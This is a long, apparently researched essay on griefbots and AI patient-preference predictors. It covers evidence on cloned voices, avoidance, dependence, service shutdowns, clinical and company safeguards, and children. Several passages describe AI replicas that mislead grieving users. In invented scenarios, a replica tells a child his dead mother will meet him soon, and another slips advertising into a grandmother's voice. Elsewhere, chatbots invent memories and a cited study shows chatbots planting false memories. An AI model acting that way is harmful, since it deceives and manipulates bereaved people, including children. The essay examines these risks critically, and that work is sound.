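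Evidence about cloned voices is thinner still. Li and Lan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people, at least two of whom had put a good deal of time and effort into rebuilding a relative's voice from recordings. The study doesn't compare them with the people who only typed. A third participant, S5, felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that calling the "AI grandma" and talking to her felt like being forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real.

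A good clone can also hurt by falling short. The writer Lottie Hayton tried replicas of her dead parents and was glad to recognise her father's voice and her mother's smile. But the mismatch between those features and everything else distressed her, and she gave up the experiment to spend her effort on her friends. Some products aren't lifelike enough to be uncanny. King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* reports that when researchers told one deathbot that they missed it, it suggested that they "take on today together, with positivity and strength".

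No published study appears to have compared text with a cloned voice among bereaved people. The closest thing to a test of lifelikeness is *Do We Need to "Be There" to Say Goodbye?* (Sio, Mann and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 45 cat lovers in Hong Kong and excluded anyone recently bereaved. For ten days the participants, who knew they were following a script, received pictures and news of a fictional cat called Wong Wong, who settled into a new home, fell ill and died on the ninth day. The researchers had randomly assigned 15 people to each of three farewells. One group saw material from a ceremony in a group chat, another could leave messages and virtual gifts on a memorial website, and the third used headsets to enter a Cantonese-style funeral hall, bow and offer incense.

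The headset group reported stronger grief on a pet-bereavement questionnaire, although general negative mood changed by similar amounts in all three groups. The website and the headset both gave people a greater sense of closure than the chat did, but the researchers detected no difference in closure in the headset's favor over the website. More immersion brought more grief with no clear gain, which is roughly what critics of lifelike replicas would predict. But 15 people per group is too few to rule out a modest gain. The farewells also differed in length, setting and what people could do, and none included a conversation with a simulated cat. Sio and colleagues measured grief soon after the farewell, when a strong reaction may simply mean that the funeral worked.

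A randomized trial could test whether a cloned voice deepens grief. Researchers would recruit bereaved adults who wanted a replica and had enough recordings to make one, then randomly assign them to a memorial archive, a text griefbot or a griefbot with a cloned voice. Both griefbots would need the same model, instructions and source material, so that only the voice differed. The archive would play the person's real voice, so comparing it with the clone would show what newly generated speech adds. A further group could hear the griefbot in a stranger's voice, to test whether any speech has the same effect.

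Everyone would complete a standard grief scale at the start and again after six and twelve months. Comtesse and Smith used one with ten items and scores from 10 to 50. The main result would have to be the average score, because the disorder is too rare. If one mourner in twenty normally develops it, detecting a doubling to one in ten would take about 435 people per group, while detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the average score would take about 175. Both figures assume the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers would also have to keep following people who gave up their replicas, since anyone who found the voice unbearable would probably be among the first to do so.

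Pizzoli and colleagues call such experiments ethically delicate and propose starting with anonymous surveys. Meanwhile, mourners are trying cloned voices on their own, with no comparison group and no one recording how they are doing a year later.

### Avoiding the fact of death

A son who talks to a replica of his dead mother every night is seeking closeness to her, but he may also be avoiding her death. Eisma and Lenferink (2023), in *Co-occurrence of approach and avoidance in prolonged grief*, measured these two tendencies separately. Their questionnaires count watching or listening to reminders of life with the person as seeking closeness, and staying away from places that confront the mourner with the death as avoidance. The son could score highly on both by talking to the replica and never visiting the grave.

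The bioethicist Craig Klugman told *Nature* that in healthy grieving, mourners stop interacting with the person and begin interacting with a mental representation that they carry with them as the first devastation subsides. SevenPonds' *Will AI "Deadbots" Change How We Grieve?* repeats his remarks. On this account, the son has to learn to supply his mother's half of the conversation himself, and a griefbot that always supplies it might keep him from learning to do so.

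Therapists already treat a similar problem. Comtesse and Smith describe a patient who had kept a young daughter's coat on the household rack for 25 years after her death. A mourner in this position may believe that moving the coat would mean forgetting the child's face. The therapist suggests moving it and then trying to recall her face without holding a photograph for reassurance. If the son opened the replica whenever his memory of his mother's face began to fade, he might never find out that he could remember it unaided.

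Rebecca Nolan's Dadbot is the individual case that best fits the charge, because it led part of her to hope that she might not completely lose her dying mother either. But she was also wary of the project, which is different from being in denial, and one case can't show how common such hopes are. People also have them without software. In *My Mother the Griefbot*, Cooperman (2025) recalls bargaining with herself after her mother died and persuading herself that her mother wasn't truly gone.

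Supporters reply that talking to a replica can be a way of facing the death. Eugenia Kuyda, quoted by Spitale and Germani, said of her Roman bot, "It's not about pretending someone's alive. It's about accepting it." Research on continuing bonds gives her some support. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* describes bereaved parents who still feel responsible for a dead child, and so feel "like a parent and not like a parent simultaneously". They can recover without giving up the relationship, but they have to rethink it in light of the death.

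By that standard, much depends on what the replica says. S5's simulated grandmother said it wanted to hug her, then apologised that it could only do so "in emptiness". S5 was overcome and apologised in return. That exchange is hard to call avoidance, since both sides of it were about the grandmother's absence. Pizzoli and colleagues also describe a small precedent for using a realistic fake to face something painful. Two women with post-traumatic stress after sexual assault confronted deepfakes of their attackers, knowing they were fake, and both reported benefits. But the women were patients in a supervised session, and they had no wish to hold on to the person they were confronting.

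Children may be the hardest case, because young children can struggle to understand that death is final. Spitale and Germani worry that a child who can still video-chat with an avatar of her mother might insist that her mother is alive. One of the people Lu and colleagues interviewed, however, thought the technology could help a child who had only a vague memory of a parent. Neither view was based on evidence from children who had used the technology.

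### Dependence

Lu and colleagues' interviews are the main source on what the public fears. In October 2024 they interviewed 25 people in Guangdong Province for 45 to 60 minutes each. All had university degrees, and most were teachers, nurses, doctors, lawyers or programmers. Several worried about becoming dependent or losing touch with other people. One said that a griefbot might keep mourners "trapped in the past", and participants also feared that a renewed sense of presence would make a later separation hurt more. They also expected griefbots to give comfort after a sudden death and a chance to say what had gone unsaid. Lu and colleagues conclude that both the comfort and the risk come from the ability to simulate a continuing presence.

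These are forecasts, and the researchers didn't look for griefbot users to interview. One of their set questions was about potential drawbacks and risks, so it isn't surprising that participants mentioned some. Twenty-three of the 25 had lost someone, but only three of them within the previous six months. The interviews show that educated people with no particular stake in the technology find the fear of dependence plausible. Other researchers sometimes state this fear more firmly. *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning*, for example, repeats a warning from earlier literature that long AI-mediated conversations may create dependency and intensify grief.

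Li and Lan's 26 participants had used simulations themselves, nine of them for a year or more. S17, a 29-year-old woman who had simulated her maternal grandmother, called the simulation "a crutch that can support me for a moment". S24, a 20-year-old man who had simulated a friend, held back because he was afraid of investing his feelings in it and being hurt again. Many were aware of the danger and limited how immersed they became. Some felt uncomfortable when the simulation seemed about to replace living people.

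Errors helped users keep their distance. When a simulation contradicted a known memory or gave an illogical answer, users became less immersed and reconsidered what they were talking to. This is the best argument in the study that more lifelike replicas carry more risk, because a replica that made fewer mistakes would give users fewer reminders that it was a simulation. Even now, errors don't reliably have this effect. When S9's simulated uncle forgot things, for example, S9 put it down to the uncle's advanced age.

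The study can't show how often dependence develops. Li and Lan recruited participants from online groups about digital mourning, took no clinical measure of grief, and had no comparison group. They acknowledge that their recruiting probably favoured people who like new technology. People who had abandoned a griefbot in distress after a month also had little reason to be in those groups.

Heavy use doesn't prove harm. S17's comparison to a crutch leaves the question open, because people use crutches while a leg heals. S3 had turned to a simulation of her grandfather after she told a friend about his death and the friend said that what was done was done and she had to move on. Grief also has no single normal course to judge her by. Pizzoli and colleagues note that its path is hard to predict, and that the same person may avoid reminders of the loss while spending energy on feeling close to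 the dead. Spitale and Germani cite earlier work in which nearly 96% of people kept up some bond with the dead, for example through dreams or talking at a graveside. Asking what the son has stopped doing to make time for his conversations would therefore reveal more than counting them.

### When the service ends

A replica may say it will stay, but the company running it can't guarantee that. When HereAfter AI closed, customers kept their recordings but could no longer converse with the replicas. According to Spitale and Germani, OpenAI once cut off Project December's access to its GPT-3 model over concerns about imitating real people without their consent. A mourner who has already lost someone can then also lose the replica that spoke as that person.

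There seems to be no study of mourners after a griefbot has shut down. The closest evidence comes from companion chatbots, whose users can experience a provider's update as the loss of an attachment figure, according to research cited in *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection*. The comparison is imperfect because those users had no human original to compare the chatbot with, but it suggests that a griefbot service can cause a second loss without closing. After an update, the son could open the app and find that the simulation of his mother no longer sounded like her.

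The reverse problem is a replica that stays active after the user no longer wants it. A University of Cambridge announcement describes an invented service, "MaNana", whose user is at first comforted by a simulation of his grandmother. After the free trial ends, it starts recommending food deliveries in her voice, and he comes to feel he has disrespected her memory and wants it turned off. This is a thought experiment, so it does not show how often such cases occur, but its business model of a free trial followed by advertising is fairly ordinary.

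Families lose older keepsakes too, such as when a phone breaks with the only copy of a voicemail on it. But a family can back up a voicemail, while a generative replica usually depends on a model that someone else owns. The end of a replica's use is not always a second bereavement, because some mourners stop after deciding they have said what they needed to say. Any study of second loss would have to separate them from mourners who are told that the service is shutting down.

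### Memories of things that may not have happened

S17 showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The reply described a windy day when S17 had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. S17 couldn't place the memory and wondered whether it was real and she had forgotten it, or the software had made it up.

This was the late stage of a process that Li and Lan trace through their interviews. At first, the conversations strengthened memories that users had supplied. S13 said that much had been vague when she tried to recall her grandmother alone, and that chatting had deepened "the precious memories between us". Then the dead came to seem better than they had been in life. S8's father had been stubborn and stern, and she said she would gradually forget that side of him because she didn't want him to become like that. Finally, users shared photographs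 and news about their current lives, and the simulation had to invent its responses. S16 shared new pictures of his village and felt that the relationship was continuing.

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls the resulting harm mnemonic distortion in a November 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026). It occurs when AI-generated misrepresentations of a dead person enter our memory and partly shape our idea of them. At worst, they replace our earlier memories.

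Her argument depends on what she calls boundary conflation. Some of a replica's sentences echo the person's messages, some extrapolate from them and some are invented, but all of them arrive in the same style from the same apparent speaker. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. You believe the unfamiliar parts because the familiar ones are right, and nothing marks the passages that the biographer made up. In the same way, an accurate turn of phrase from the son's replica would make whatever followed it more believable. Ward adds that people tend to overrate the accuracy of language models, that they credit a responsive source with more ability than a static one, and that grief can impair thinking.

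Many users say they want closeness rather than information, as most of Manning and colleagues' participants did. Ward doesn't think wanting closeness protects them. If the son asks the replica what it makes of the election, he comes away with a belief about what his mother would have thought, even if he wasn't looking for one.

There is experimental evidence that chatbots can plant false memories, though not of the dead. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. People interviewed by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a written survey. The number hadn't fallen a week later. The researchers wrote the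 questions to mislead, which a griefbot's makers presumably don't do, and the participants had watched strangers for a few minutes. Memories of a grandmother known for many years might be harder to alter. But S17 had nothing like the video to check the scarf against.

S8's case is weaker evidence than it looks, because she doubted the story and it could be true. Users whose memories had really changed would no longer wonder whether such a story was true, so an interviewer could not identify them. It is also unclear whether distortion deepens grief. S8 may well be happier remembering a gentler father. Her loss, if it is one, is that she knows him less well, and any siblings may not recognise the man she describes.

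Ward concedes that memory is reconstructive even without a replica. It can shift when a mourner pictures how her father would have taken some news, or when her brother tells an old story differently. Photographs and recordings shape it too. A family that takes out its cameras only at weddings and on holidays will gradually remember a cheerful mother. Ward regards a photograph as safer because it adds no new claims about the person. That seems right, although an album can still mislead by leaving things out. A relative who was there can often say what is missing, but an event that a replica invents is harder to contradict because nobody can remember that it didn't happen.

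She also holds that the danger depends on how a replica is designed. If S17's chatbot had marked which details came from her own notes and which it had generated, she would have known at once that she had never told it about a scarf.

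## The case for optional use with human support

Rather than ban griefbots or leave them on open sale, some researchers would let a mourner choose to use one for a limited time, with another person checking on how it is going. They disagree about who that person should be and which mourners should have the choice.

### Griefbots as medical devices

Lindemann (2022) made the strictest proposal in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, which was to classify griefbots as medical devices for treating prolonged grief disorder. A maker would have to show through several phases of testing that its product didn't harm users and did help patients with the disorder. Only people diagnosed with the disorder could then use it, under the supervision of a psychologist or psychiatrist, and they couldn't use it constantly.

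Like the bioethicist Craig Klugman, Lindemann thinks that a mourner has to turn the bond with the dead person into an inner one. A griefbot keeps part of that bond outside the mourner, on a company's server, and Lindemann calls the result a continuing pseudo-bond. A granddaughter who depends on a griefbot can't easily refuse a price rise, and she may well look at a T-shirt that the bot recommends while speaking as her grandmother. Classifying griefbots as medical would make her conversations patient data, which ought to rule out such hidden advertising.

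Lindemann acknowledged having no empirical evidence of how griefbots affect grief. Rebecca Nolan, who built a bot of her late father, has since described something very like the harm Lindemann predicted. Nolan was 14 when he died, and for years she imagined telling him about her life and hearing his answers. She told CTV News in July 2026 that since she made the bot, it is as if he "has been removed outside of me and lives inside of a computer". Nolan's regret is a single case, so it doesn't show how common this harm is.

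Restricting griefbots to diagnosed patients is harder to defend. The evidence that such patients might benefit came from a Korean mother with prolonged grief, who met an avatar of her dead daughter in virtual reality. She seemed to find it both distressing and comforting, and felt that she could finally say goodbye. But as Lindemann acknowledges, this was a single scripted encounter. A replica might also most easily intensify yearning in people with the disorder. By Lu and colleagues' figure for natural deaths, about one mourner in ten develops the disorder, so the rule would exclude the other nine. The son whose mother died in October and who wanted to talk to her at Christmas couldn't qualify before April.

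The idea has since found both support and criticism. In The Hastings Center's *Griefbots Are Here, Raising Questions of Privacy and Well-being*, Klugman suggested in passing that the US Food and Drug Administration might approve griefbots and mental health professionals might prescribe them. The University of Cambridge researchers who invented the fictional MaNana service thought this proposal too narrow and restrictive because it covers only products meant to help with grief. MaNana's user, for example, lost her grandmother seven years ago and is no longer grieving but just misses her.

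Hatherley and colleagues add that regulation would be difficult in practice. A regulator could identify Project December, which openly sells simulations of the dead. But Replika and Character.ai offer companions, which some users turn into simulations of dead relatives. Most of the mourners whom Li and Lan interviewed had done the same with the general-purpose chatbot Doubao. A rule written for griefbots would miss all of these, while a rule that covered them would classify software that people also use for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes, as a medical device.

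In April 2026 Hatherley and colleagues still treated classification as an open question. They also feared that in Europe, where separate bodies handle data protection and medical devices, companies could exploit disputes over which rules apply. Jason Ward writes in *The right to stay dead* (CBA National Magazine, 2026) that the law in most of Canada can't stop people from making a replica of someone they loved, whatever their reason.

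### A replica in the consulting room

Hatherley and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen pay more attention to the setting than to the product. They imagine Eric, a man in his twenties whose mother has died of cancer. Using a replica of her is therapy, in their sense, when a therapist suggests that he make one and talk to it over the coming week. He keeps a journal of how he felt during and after the conversations, and he and the therapist go through it at the next session. It isn't therapy if he makes the replica on his own and finds it comforting, or if he ends up spending hours a day with it and a therapist helps him stop.

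The first proposal builds on the empty-chair exercise, in which a grieving patient speaks to the dead person as though they were in the room, then switches position and answers for them. In one session, the therapist Robert Neimeyer worked with Maria, a 45-year-old grieving a terminated pregnancy. Maria told her daughter that she had still loved her. Neimeyer suggested the present tense, "I do love you." Maria repeated it, hesitated, and began to talk about what she herself had needed.

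A replica would take over the dead person's side of the conversation. The therapist might first ask the client to write a letter to the dead person, then move on to the empty chair, and only then bring in the replica, which is more vivid. Alternatively, conversations with the replica could begin soon after the death and gradually taper off, an approach Hatherley and colleagues call "soft goodbyes".

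Hatherley and colleagues cite several studies in which the empty-chair exercise reduced the symptoms of complicated grief, but those results may not carry over to replicas. In the ordinary exercise, the patient has to find the words for both sides, whereas a replica uses a language model to supply the dead person's side. If the benefit comes from the effort of answering as the dead person, the replica removes that benefit. A model can also say things that the patient would never have imagined the dead person saying. A replica of Christi Angel's late partner told her, a practising Christian, that he was "in hell". Hatherley and colleagues accept that such surprises could either help or destabilise a patient, and that only research can settle which.

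In their second proposal, building the replica is itself the therapy. Art therapists already ask bereaved patients to draw the person they lost, fill a memory box or make a scrapbook, because choosing what to include means deciding how to remember them. Similarly, a son building a replica of his mother would have to work out how she talked and decide which of her contradictions to keep. If he held back her messages from the divorce, the therapist could ask him why. Current services leave little room for this, since they typically offer a menu of ready-made personality traits. The second proposal seems the safer of the two, because a patient could make all these choices without ever switching the replica on.

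### How much a therapist can prevent

Hatherley and colleagues answer five objections and argue that the clinical setting reduces most of the risks, but it reduces only some of them.

Critics say that replicas obstruct natural grieving by letting people avoid their emotions. Defenders reply that antidepressants aren't natural either, yet doctors give them to mourners, and that a treatment should be judged by whether it works. This reply doesn't address the concern about avoidance. It also exposes a weakness in the case for replicas, because antidepressants went through trials, and Hatherley and colleagues themselves say that the evidence on replicas is missing.

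On deception, they argue that an imaginary conversation has to feel real to do any good, and that most users know they are talking to a simulation. They also trust therapists to recognise patients who might mistake it for the dead person. Practitioners already advise against exercises like the empty chair for people with severe traumatic stress, symptoms of delusion, or religious convictions that rule out a purely symbolic conversation with the dead. The clinical setting helps most here, because nobody running a commercial griefbot website would know whether a new customer believes his dead wife is alive. But screening wouldn't catch everyone. Nolan knew her bot was fake, and she still ended up asking it whether any part of her father was in there.

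Their answer on addiction is less convincing. They point out that drug companies also profit from dependence, and that medicine manages this with regulation instead of giving up on drugs. But the article they cite on those incentives is about the opioid epidemic, in which many people became dependent on painkillers their doctors had prescribed. A prescription offers limited protection once the patient takes the product home, as Eric does. If he stays up with his mother's replica until three every morning, his therapist learns about it from his own journal at the next appointment.

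Other critics object that the dead person may not have agreed to the simulation or may be misrepresented by it. A therapist might even misrepresent the person deliberately, for instance by leaving out an abusive parent's hostile language so that the patient can work towards forgiveness. Hatherley and colleagues compare this to the liberties actors take, and think it reasonable in a private session. Privacy does limit the damage to the parent's reputation, but the patient may have forgiven a milder character rather than the parent. A therapist who edits a replica this way ought to tell the patient what is missing.

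The last objection is that deepfakes could serve the same purpose more safely. In this kind of therapy, manipulated video gives the therapist the dead person's appearance, and the therapist controls the conversation. Hatherley and colleagues reply that the patient then has no part in creating the likeness, and that no therapist could match a model trained on the dead person's writing. But a patient could spend several sessions briefing the therapist, which would involve many of the same choices. Exact phrasing also seems less important, since therapists have used an empty chair in this exercise for years. If replicas are acceptable because a clinician is in charge, deepfakes have the advantage because the clinician also controls the words.

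A therapist can therefore decide who gets a replica and can notice if it does harm, though perhaps a week late. To control its use at night, the clinic would have to keep the replica on its premises. Hatherley and colleagues don't recommend clinical use of replicas in their current form.

### Three invented services

Many people will use griefbots without seeing a therapist, so the Cambridge researchers asked what the companies should do. In 2024 they described three imaginary products. One of them, MaNana, has two faults. Its free version slips advertisements into the simulated grandmother's conversation, and the user can delete her own account but not the replica.

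Paren't is for bereaved children. Anna, who is dying, uploads her messages and recordings and corrects the replica's answers. She and her husband, John, agree that their eight-year-old son, Sam, will use the replica after her death. When Sam refers to her in the past tense, the replica corrects him and promises that she will always be there. Later it starts to describe how they will soon meet in person. John doesn't notice any of this, but he sees Sam talking to the replica more and more and assumes that it's working.

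In the third story, a 67-year-old man in palliative care, Henry, secretly builds a replica of himself with a service called Stay and leaves it to his adult children. His son, Simon, ignores the invitation and gets many reminders, including emails from the replica. His daughter, Rebecca, finds the replica comforting at first and then exhausting. After talking it over with Simon, she asks the company to switch it off. The company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance.

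The researchers drew safeguards for companies from these stories. Only adults should have access. Companies should make it obvious that the user is talking to an AI and explain the risks before the first conversation, much as broadcasters warn people with epilepsy about flashing images. Both the person being represented and the person who will talk to the replica should consent. Since a company can rarely check what a dead person agreed to, it should at least ask the family whether they discussed how that person wanted to be remembered. Companies should also provide a respectful way to retire every replica, either at the request of the person who made it or after a long period without use.

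Invented stories can't show whether these safeguards would work. Disclosure looks the least dependable, because people in Manning and colleagues' study readily called an AI narrator "grandpa". Automatic retirement could also remove a replica that a family still wants. The researchers mention Google's policy of deleting accounts unused for two years. Under that rule, a family that brought out a grandfather's replica only for weddings might find it gone.

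### The relative who never asked

Simon's father made the choice for him. The Cambridge researchers would require a company to get a relative's consent before introducing that person to a replica. They would also confine each replica to its own platform, with no outside notifications or social media appearances.

That settles who may contact whom, but families will face harder cases. Suppose the son keeps a replica of his mother and his sister wants nothing to do with it. She should be able to listen to the six hours of tape without going through the replica, so someone has to store the originals separately. He should also not tell her what "Mum said" last night. If she objects to the replica existing at all, either he gives it up or she accepts it. Simon and Rebecca avoided this conflict only because they both wanted theirs gone. Use is also hardly optional if a hospice offers a griefbot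 because it has no counsellor.

Many people think they wouldn't want a griefbot. CTV News reported that 75% of Canadians polled by Willful, a Canadian estate-planning company, didn't want a partner's memories and personality made into a chatbot after death. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reported that the figure in Ontario was 76%, and that only 6% said they would want to keep chatting with a loved one this way. Neither report gives the number of people polled or explains how Willful chose them.

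A person imagining a partner's death may also answer differently from a person living through it. CTV News cites another survey, by the AI-based company Empathy, of more than 6,000 people in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. Grieving people were more likely than the general population to consider AI tools, a much broader category than griefbots. Seven in ten of the grieving people felt traditional systems hadn't given them the support they needed. Together, the surveys are a reason to create a replica only if the person who would use it asks for one. They are weak evidence for a ban, since even 6% of bereaved partners would be many people.

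### Children

A child can't make this choice alone. The Cambridge researchers would exclude children from these services because so little is known about the effects. Manning, who led the first-person and third-person study, lost his sister when he was a child. In HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026), he considers what might have happened if ChatGPT had answered him as his sister when he was eleven, "late at night without supervision", and calls it "a very scary thought". He also thinks such conversations can bring people closure.

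Professionals who work with bereaved children seem more open to the idea in general terms. In *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children*, Yockel, Sleiman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 294 people who said they had supported families through a parent's cancer or other long illness. Of these, 93.2% agreed that an AI likeness of a dead parent could help a grieving child if the parent had given permission and helped build it. Just over half would use such a tool with children aged 5 to 10 (55.8%) or 11 to 17 (52%), and 8.2% would use it with children under three.

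The answers changed when the questions turned to a child losing a parent to cancer, with 49% saying the technology should not be available. The other 51% would first introduce it at the parent's diagnosis, during treatment or in hospice care. Nobody chose to wait until after the death.

Yockel and colleagues think professionals became more cautious as the case became more specific. The questions also differed, since a person can believe that a likeness might help and still not want to offer it. The preference for an early start is almost the opposite of Lindemann's proposal, under which nobody could have a replica until months after the death. An early start has the clear advantage that the parent can still explain to the child what the replica is and isn't.

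These figures need some caution. The survey was open for about 48 hours and offered a $10 reward, and two-thirds of the responses came through a social media post. The researchers discarded 63 of the 357 responses as duplicates or unreliable. Of the remaining respondents, 69% were men, which is strange because the group was mostly psychologists, nurses and child life specialists (hospital staff who help children cope with illness), and most Americans in those jobs are women. Yockel and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited ways to check who had answered. They advise professionals to rely on traditional methods for now.

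Respondents could choose more than one party to control such a tool, and 62.6% chose the surviving caregiver and 59.2% health professionals, while 11.2% chose private companies. In practice, an adult would have to open the replica, sit with the child and close it again, and it would not be on the child's own phone. The child also needs more than one chance to refuse, because an eight-year-old may say yes to please her father and can't know what the replica is like until she has used it.

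### A protocol for one mourner

Any protocol for accompanied use has to borrow from related practices because evidence on replicas in therapy is missing. A cautious protocol for the son might look like this.

| Step | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Before anyone builds a replica, a therapist interviews him, measures his grief on a standard scale and checks for severe traumatic stress and delusions. | Practitioners use similar exclusions for the empty chair. Untested for replicas. |
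| First steps | He writes his mother a letter, then tries the empty chair. If that is enough, he stops there. | Studies support the empty chair. Moving on to a replica is only a proposal. |
| Session limits | He has up to six weekly text conversations of 20 minutes each, with the therapist in the room and no cloned voice. | Manning and colleagues held single sessions of about this length with 16 people, but didn't measure their grief. Repeated sessions are untested. |
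| Between sessions | The clinic keeps the login. He writes a journal, and the replica sends him nothing. | Untested. |
| Pause | He takes two weeks off if his grief score rises twice running, if he starts dropping friends or work, or if he begins to doubt that she is dead. | Untested. |
| Exit | He and the therapist set the last date at the start. He says goodbye, decides whether to delete the replica, and keeps the original messages and tapes. | Untested. |
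| Referral | If his grief is still disabling six months after the death, he has an assessment for prolonged grief disorder. Suicidal thoughts mean urgent care at once. | Grief counselling and cognitive-behavioural therapy have shown some efficacy for the disorder, according to Lu and colleagues. Referral after using a replica is untested. |

The numbers in the table are judgement calls. Nolan's long conversation with her bot lasted about two hours, and she told CTV News that it became distressing after an hour and a half, so a limit well under 90 minutes seems sensible. The way she stopped using the bot is also worth copying. When she asked whether any of her father was in there, the bot said that it was only an imitation and would understand if she needed to walk away. She did, and hasn't spoken to it since. A replica in a clinic would have to answer that question honestly every time, even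 if it meant dropping the mother's character mid-sentence.

A trial could show whether the replica adds anything to the letter and the empty-chair exercise. Every patient would do both. Half of them, chosen at random, would then use the replica, while the rest spent the same number of sessions on more work with the chair. The number of sessions would need to match because any benefit might otherwise come from more time with a therapist.

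Six weeks with a therapist is a lot for a man who may only miss his mother, and Lu and colleagues note that conventional therapy is often hard to get when people need it. For most mourners, the human support would have to come from a friend or relative. A friend can't make a diagnosis, but can agree on an end date with him and ask what he has stopped doing to make time for the replica. Cheryl-Anne Cait, who studies bereavement at Wilfrid Laurier University, described a similar test to CTV News, saying that a griefbot becomes a problem when someone is so engaged with it that they are no longer engaged with their own life and family.

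The friend has to know about the replica first. Cait thinks that more people use griefbots than publicly admit it, and Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which mourners hid even ordinary continuing bonds because they feared others would think the bonds unhealthy. The son is more likely to mention his evening conversations to someone he expects to react calmly.

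## The case for AI agents that represent a person's decisions

The doctor asked the son about resuscitation while his mother was alive but unconscious. Many families face a decision like this. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites research in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to make an important treatment decision when one came up. Supporters of decision agents think software could help, because relatives often guess the patient's wishes wrong and find the task distressing, and some patients have no relatives to ask.

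### How well relatives predict

Researchers test how well relatives predict a person's treatment choices by asking both about hypothetical illnesses and comparing their answers. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) report in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* that relatives are right 54% to 68% of the time, where random guessing would score 50%. Doctors do worse than relatives. Howard and colleagues also cite studies in which relatives' predictions didn't improve after families discussed the subject beforehand.

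Relatives may partly be reporting their own values. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in which surrogates' recommendations about life-sustaining treatment for people with dementia seemed to depend on the surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. If 80 people in 100 would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always answers "refuse" will be right 80% of the time. A score of 68% could therefore be respectable or poor, depending on how much the people in the study agreed with one another. The same caution applies to accuracy scores for software.

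Howard and colleagues cite a study in which a third of people deciding for a relative in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Watching a relative die in intensive care is itself traumatic, so predicting the patient's wishes better might relieve only some of this distress. Attempts to give families more information and emotional support haven't reliably helped, and one may have made the symptoms worse.

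Other patients have nobody to make decisions for them. Courts sometimes appoint a guardian to make medical decisions for vulnerable older people, according to the University of Michigan's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*. The researchers urge adults to name a decision-maker while they can, especially in Michigan and other states where the law doesn't automatically give a relative that role.

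### Predicting from people like her

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, or PPP. Researchers would survey a large, representative sample of the public, recording characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion, along with the treatments each person would want in hypothetical illnesses. They would then fit a statistical model that predicts those choices from the characteristics. When a patient couldn't say what she wanted, the hospital would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

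Suppose that 70 of every 100 women like the mother would refuse resuscitation after a severe stroke. The predictor would then estimate a 70% chance that she would refuse. If doctors withheld resuscitation from all 100 women on that basis, they would be right about 70 and wrong about 30. The predictor could improve on this only by finding another characteristic that distinguished the 30 from the rest.

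Rid and Wendler, as summarised by Funer and Hempeler, suggested three ways of using the result. It could be something for the family and the doctor to discuss, a weak default that applied unless the surrogate objected, or a strong default that could be set aside only for a compelling reason.

Howard and colleagues asked 26 people in the United States who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult about the idea. Twenty-one supported it if it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. The other five did not find it useful because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Participants generally thought the surrogate should control whether and how to use a predictor, even if the patient had wanted something else. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

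Philosophers objected instead that the PPP uses the wrong kind of evidence. The mother's age and religion aren't her reasons for wanting anything. If the PPP predicts her choice correctly, that is because she happens to resemble other people, and critics doubt that this respects her as someone who once made her own decisions.

### The personalised version

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) designed the P4, described in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, largely to meet that complaint. The P4, which they call a "digital psychological twin", would be a large language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient. Her family and doctors could ask it about her likely wishes.

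In their example, S is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might predict that most women of her age and background would want it to stop, but a P4 trained on S's own writing might predict that she would want it to continue.

The simplest version of such an agent would learn from the patient's emails, posts and medical records. Others would add her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or her choices in specially designed trade-offs, perhaps presented as a phone game. If she had already lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about her. A final version would start from a model trained on population surveys, which would give it a better fallback than general internet text. Developers could give medical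 material more influence by training on it more times than on, say, her shopping history.

The P4 is meant to predict both what the patient would choose and how they would want the decision made. Some people care more about their family's involvement than about any particular treatment. But Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning how often relatives misjudge patients' wishes. The P4 should also estimate how sure the patient would be. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious difficulty, because language models can sound confident even without good evidence for their answers.

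### What researchers have built

Nobody has finished a P4. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues said in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were still working on a prototype. The nearest thing to a P4 comes from a team that includes Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the proposal.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used conventional machine learning on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. The team trained one model on demographic facts, a second on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer data about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best average accuracy was 70.6%. This is good evidence that software can match relatives on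 this one question, but 70.6% is only slightly above the top of the range for relatives and means the prediction is wrong for almost three people in ten.

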